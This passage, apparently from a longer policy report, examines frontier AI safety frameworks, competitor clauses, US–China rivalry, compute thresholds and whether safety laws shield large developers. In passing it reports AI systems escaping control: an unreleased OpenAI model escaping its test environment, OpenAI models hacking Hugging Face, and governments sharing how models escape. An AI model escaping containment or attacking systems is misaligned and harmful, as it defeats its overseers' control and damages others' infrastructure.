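Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. A reasonable argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before but still inconvenience its customers.

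The least careful company could end up setting the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's model blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's equally capable model blocks 20 percent. OpenAI could lower its figure to 30 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The third condition should prevent this in most cases, because some people who misuse OpenAI's model wouldn't find or switch to the rival's. But OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

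Other developers have had similar clauses. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed lower safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others did. Both companies have since revised their policies.

OpenAI's clause has remained in place for much of 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

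There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause, and it would have to say so publicly if it did. Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in November arguably gave OpenAI a reason to use it, but OpenAI was making its own requirements stricter at the time.

These clauses could matter more now that SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a framework allows weaker safeguards in response to a rival, the developer could weaken them without breaking that requirement.

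### What happened when OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI set its rivals an example of restraint in August 2026, when it paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. At a staff meeting reported in September, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that they may find it hard to agree. Less than three weeks after that report, OpenAI and its main American competitors signed the Accord, which contains no pause.

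It is hard to tell how OpenAI's pause affected anyone else. Moonshot and Anthropic both released stronger models that autumn, but they had probably been working on them for months. Moonshot decided to remove hacking material from its model's training, which is the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI's caution had made Moonshot careless, although Moonshot may have had its own reasons.

The pause didn't completely halt OpenAI's business either. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra by early September, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing some training may therefore have helped it serve customers as well as improve safety.

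OpenAI has since argued for rules that would bind its competitors too. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it supports "collective action among frontier labs" together with government measures that change companies' incentives and help them monitor each other. On 30 November, it proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. This position fits Gan's model, in which every developer would gain from a common rule but none would gain by following it alone. It also fits the simpler explanation that a company forced to slow down would like its rivals to do the same.

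### Rivalry between the United States and China

American politicians and AI companies often argue that safety rules would help China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the United States should outrace China in innovation rather than burden developers with "European-style regulations". Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values.

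The argument against American restraint is strongest if the first country to develop a very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, and if China would keep going whatever the United States did. By holding back, the United States would then give up the lead without preventing the danger, because China would build the same systems a little later. The leading country might also have more influence over any international rules.

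Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes each of its assumptions:

- **That a lead would last.** Capabilities spread quickly. The difference in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.
- **That rules slow companies down.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
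- **That moving faster makes a country safer.** A country without safeguards is more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control, including its own.

The first reply supports caution less clearly than Abiri suggests. If a lead lasts only a few months, a country gains little by giving up safety to extend it, but a long delay could also use up the whole lead. The figures are old, though the best Chinese models were still only months behind in late 2026. China also has much less computing power, which limits how widely it can use even an equally good model.

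Whether the second reply holds depends on the rule. Publishing clear criteria sped up reviews of medical devices, but American investors made fewer deals in Europe after the GDPR. Complying with the state AI laws probably costs too little to affect the race with China, though a law that delayed every new model by several months could affect it.

The third reply is the most convincing, because a country's own mistakes can harm it even if it wins the race. An American model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers Americans whether or not China has a similar model.

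Abiri also argues that fear of falling behind has weakened rules in both China and the United States. In 2023, China removed a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI, and Reuters described the final version as "far less onerous". China still required security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and changes to the rules. If competition was the reason, China was responding to American speed, since the United States had no comparable law, so this example doesn't support the idea that American caution would make China careless.

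The United States and China have begun to discuss shared limits on AI. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

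These commitments, as the governments have described them, don't limit how fast companies in either country develop AI. The incident channel could still make both sides more careful. If one government tells the other how a model escaped its controls, the other can check its own companies' models for the same fault before it causes an accident.

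## Do AI safety rules protect the largest developers from competition?

The AI safety laws now in force probably do little to protect the largest developers from competition. The American state laws impose their full duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and complying costs far less than training a model. But a law that relied only on a fixed compute threshold could burden start-ups within a few years, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

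### Why a large developer might want a rule

Critics say leading developers support safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the Trump administration's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would serve its own interests.

Large developers could plausibly support safety rules in order to limit competition. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Suppose a rule costs the company $10 million a year, and the company keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue after running costs. The rule would pay for itself if it stopped competitors from taking about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue. A company's willingness to bear the cost is therefore poor evidence that it is acting against its own interests.

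Defenders of the rules reply that the cost of training a model keeps new firms out. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A final training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then cost about $14 million. At the two smaller Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied, the final run made up 12 to 23 percent of research computing, so a developer at this scale might spend $60 million to $115 million on research computing. The Future Society's method gives a compliance cost of just under €1 million for such a model, or 1 to 2 percent of that research computing bill.

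Anthropic gave a different reason for endorsing California's SB 53. It argued that without the law, developers would face growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete, whereas the law would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". This also helps Anthropic commercially, since it already pays for such work and some rivals may not. But safety rules are meant to remove the advantage of being careless. Such a rule protects incumbents unfairly only if an equally careful small firm has to pay proportionately more.

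### The fight over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented proposals the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

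Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

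Sacks, who had left the administration by then, objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks said that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, and that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

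The strength of this objection depends on whether the final law tests developers' revenue or spending as well as their compute. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover only developers that exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that spent $115 million on research computing and had little revenue would be exempt. If Congress kept only the compute test, the start-up would have to comply.

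A model trained with a hundredth of the computation isn't necessarily a hundredth as dangerous. Some leading open-weight models were trained with only about half of 10²⁵ FLOP, yet such models have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. A threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would exempt start-ups, but also models that could do serious harm.

Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability spares developers the approval paperwork, but it usually has no exemption for small firms. A start-up whose model caused an accident could face the same claim as Google, with far less money to pay it. Sacks has an interest in the outcome because he co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups.

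Safety advocates had the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft unfavourably with the version of the FRONTIER Act then before Congress:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
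- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer and its users.
- The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer fill the gap.

Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

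The two sets of critics can't easily both be right about the cost. The bill would be a serious barrier to start-ups only if its duties were expensive, and safety advocates complained that they weren't. If audits became as cheap and undemanding as Bullock feared, they would hardly keep a start-up out of the market.

Anthropic's clearest gain from the draft bill would have been protection against the government suspending its models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government ordered two of Anthropic's models offline in June, and that the draft would have barred any agency from suspending a model except through the court process. Anthropic had a strong private interest in this protection, but its competitors would have gained it too.

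Within days Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would change it. States would still have a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether a laboratory can shut down its own models. He defended the use of courts, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

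The change could make audits more rigorous and more expensive. If three states each set their own standards for evaluators, a developer might need three audits, and the cost would weigh most on the smallest companies the law covered.

Amodei has since set out five things that AI legislation should include, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*.

### How many developers do the rules cover?

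Most developers don't publish how much computation they use, so any count is rough. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. The think tank interface expected the safety chapter of the EU's Code to cover 5 to 15 providers. CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026, but developers have released several larger ones since. These figures suggest the following worldwide ranges for late 2026:

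| Test | Where it applies | Developers covered, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | EU safety duties | 10 to 20 |
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Anthropic's June framework | 8 to 15 |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Basic duties in California, New York and Illinois | 3 to 10 |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in revenue | Full duties in those states | 3 to 8 |

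The revenue test makes little difference at 10²⁶ FLOP today, because few companies can afford a training run of that size without large revenues or a rich parent company. The main exceptions are start-ups that rely on investors' money.

If the rules used Anthropic's tests for coverage instead of California's, they would cover perhaps half a dozen more developers. Most would be large companies that train somewhat smaller models, so the change would mainly extend the rules to Anthropic's rivals that can afford to comply. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic wants to shut out start-ups.

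### Why a fixed threshold catches more firms each year

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP stays the same while the price of computation falls. Cottier and colleagues found that spending on the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that growth continued and the price of computation halved every two years, the computation used by the largest run would grow about 11.5-fold every two years (2.4 × 2.4 × 2).

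| Year | Cost of a final run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cost of a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Largest run as a multiple of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $14 million | $139 million | 100 |
| 2028 | $7 million | $69 million | About 1,150 |
| 2030 | $3.5 million | $35 million | About 13,000 |

Compliance would also take a growing share of a small developer's budget. If compliance costs stayed near €1 million while the price of computation fell, they would rise from 1–2 percent of research computing costs in 2026 to 4–8 percent in 2030. Defenders are therefore right that training is the main barrier today, but their argument weakens each year that a compute threshold remains the only criterion and isn't changed.

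In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. If each developer had trained five of the models above 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 to 60 developers would be over that threshold. That would be a large increase, but most Silicon Valley companies would still be below it.

A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold can exempt a capable model even while it burdens a harmless start-up.

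The computation is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed training runs, or the computation it used to generate artificial training data. If two states counted differently, the same model could exceed the threshold in only one of them.

### Updating the threshold or regulating the company

A legislature could let an agency raise or lower the threshold as technology changes. Anthropic's framework proposes a review at least once a year, while *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests one every three or six months. In comments to California's policy working group, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommended that the law name who updates the threshold and give them the information and expertise they need. LawAI would use computation as a first filter, alongside exemptions, tiers of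 duties and tests of what a model can do.

The threshold could instead move automatically. For example, a law could cover every model that used at least a tenth as much computation as the largest so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, so the number of regulated firms would stay fairly stable. But at the growth rates in the table, the threshold would exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in 2028. A start-up could then train a model with as much computation as today's most powerful ones without having to test it.

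Adding a revenue or spending test protects small firms more directly. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered a model only if its training also cost at least $100 million. On the assumptions above, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost enough to be covered in 2026 but not in 2028. The disadvantage is that a small company with a dangerous model is exempt.

Companies can also manipulate whatever number the law uses to decide which developers it covers. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million to develop its V3 model, but left out the cost of another model that had helped to train it. They recommend covering any developer that exceeds either a cost threshold or a compute threshold. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that exceed a compute threshold and are also large, which exempts more small firms than Casper and colleagues'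 design but leaves more loopholes.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. A developer that spent more than a set amount on AI research each year would have to manage the risks of everything it did, including how it used its models internally and protected its research secrets. It couldn't avoid the rules by training a smaller model or using a new method. Start-ups would be exempt until they reached the spending threshold, so this design seems the least likely to protect incumbents. But it would also exempt a developer below the threshold that released an open-weight model that was good at hacking.

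Rules could take into account both a developer's size and its model's abilities. Large companies would have the full set of duties, while a small developer would have to run one cheap test for dangerous abilities and would take on more duties only if its model failed. This depends on someone building a reliable test that a start-up can afford.

### Firms that build on someone else's model

Most AI start-ups rent a frontier model or adapt an open-weight one instead of training their own, so a safety law affects them mainly through their suppliers. If developers passed on a compliance cost of 0.3 percent, a start-up that spent $1 million a year on access to a model would pay $3,000 more. Losing the model would hurt it far more, as Anthropic's customers found when the government took Fable 5 offline. A start-up that can quickly switch suppliers is less exposed to both price increases and loss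 of access.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $14 million. A start-up that adapts the model to legal work with 10²² FLOP would spend about $14,000 and use a thousandth of the threshold.

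Whether SB 53 applies likewise depends on how much computation the company itself has used. Casper and colleagues recommend the same approach for open-weight models, since a start-up often can't find out how much computation went into a model it downloaded. They would count the earlier computation if the same developer had released the model within about the previous six months, because a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and finish it without counting the earlier work.

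More firms could eventually cross the EU's limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that developers used perhaps 10 to 20 percent of a model's training computation on the later stages, which teach it to reason and follow instructions. They added that many observers expected this share to grow. If it reached 40 percent, a company that downloaded a basic model and redid those stages on the same scale would have a developer's duties.

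Open-weight developers have a harder problem, because some duties assume that a developer still controls its model. Anthropic's framework would let an agency act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account", and in extreme cases require the developer to restrict access. A company that had already published the model's weights couldn't do this, so the agency might stop it from releasing further models. This burden reflects a difference in risk, but it would also help companies that sell only closed models.

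In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter opposing the limits. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and that Anthropic, also one of the largest developers, didn't sign. He argues that Anthropic says it opposes a ban but would restrict what makes open models useful. This episode is better evidence than the compute threshold that safety rules protect large developers, because open models compete directly with Anthropic on price. But Nvidia has an interest too, since it sells chips to those who run open models.

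### No measured effect so far

Nobody appears to have measured whether an AI safety law has reduced the number of new developers, cut their funding or driven any out of business. Sacks's warning about start-ups is a prediction. Research on privacy law and French labour rules gives reason to take it seriously, but neither set of rules resembles a law that covers only a handful of very large companies.

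Any effect on competition would be hard to detect. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and AI investment has grown so fast that a small loss would not be noticeable in the total. Researchers could look for companies that stay just below a threshold, as French firms do at 49 employees. If many developers trained models with slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP and few with slightly more, the law would be the likely reason. But fewer than a dozen developers are near that size, so the pattern could easily be chance.

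### Who lobbied for and against the rules?

Developers' positions on AI safety rules don't divide clearly by size. If the rules mainly protected large firms, we would expect the largest to support them and smaller ones to object.

Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI, which was larger, opposed it. Anthropic also listed the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP among the things it wanted improved. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has campaigned against state AI laws on behalf of start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". That campaign fits the claim that safety rules protect the largest developers, except that the firm also owns part of OpenAI.

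New York's RAISE Act divided the industry differently. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that the bill's multimillion-dollar fines could be a real risk to smaller companies. That objection would be unexpected from a company trying to drive smaller competitors out of business. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. After Governor Hochul negotiated a milder version, both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for it.

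In Europe, Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, although few companies could comply more easily. In July 2025, Mistral, which is much smaller, joined other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act and also agreed to sign the Code.

A company's existing habits and business model seem to predict its position on safety rules better than its size does. Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires, while Meta had built its AI strategy around open-weight models. Companies also changed their positions after particular events. For example, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law after its models hacked Hugging Face.

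The content of the laws is better evidence that they protect the largest developers from competition than the list of their supporters is. Laws that mostly require what the leading companies already do cost those companies almost nothing, but a firm that has just reached $500 million in revenue may have to build a safety team and hire an auditor for the first time. If that cost $2 million a year, it would be 0.4 percent of the firm's revenue.
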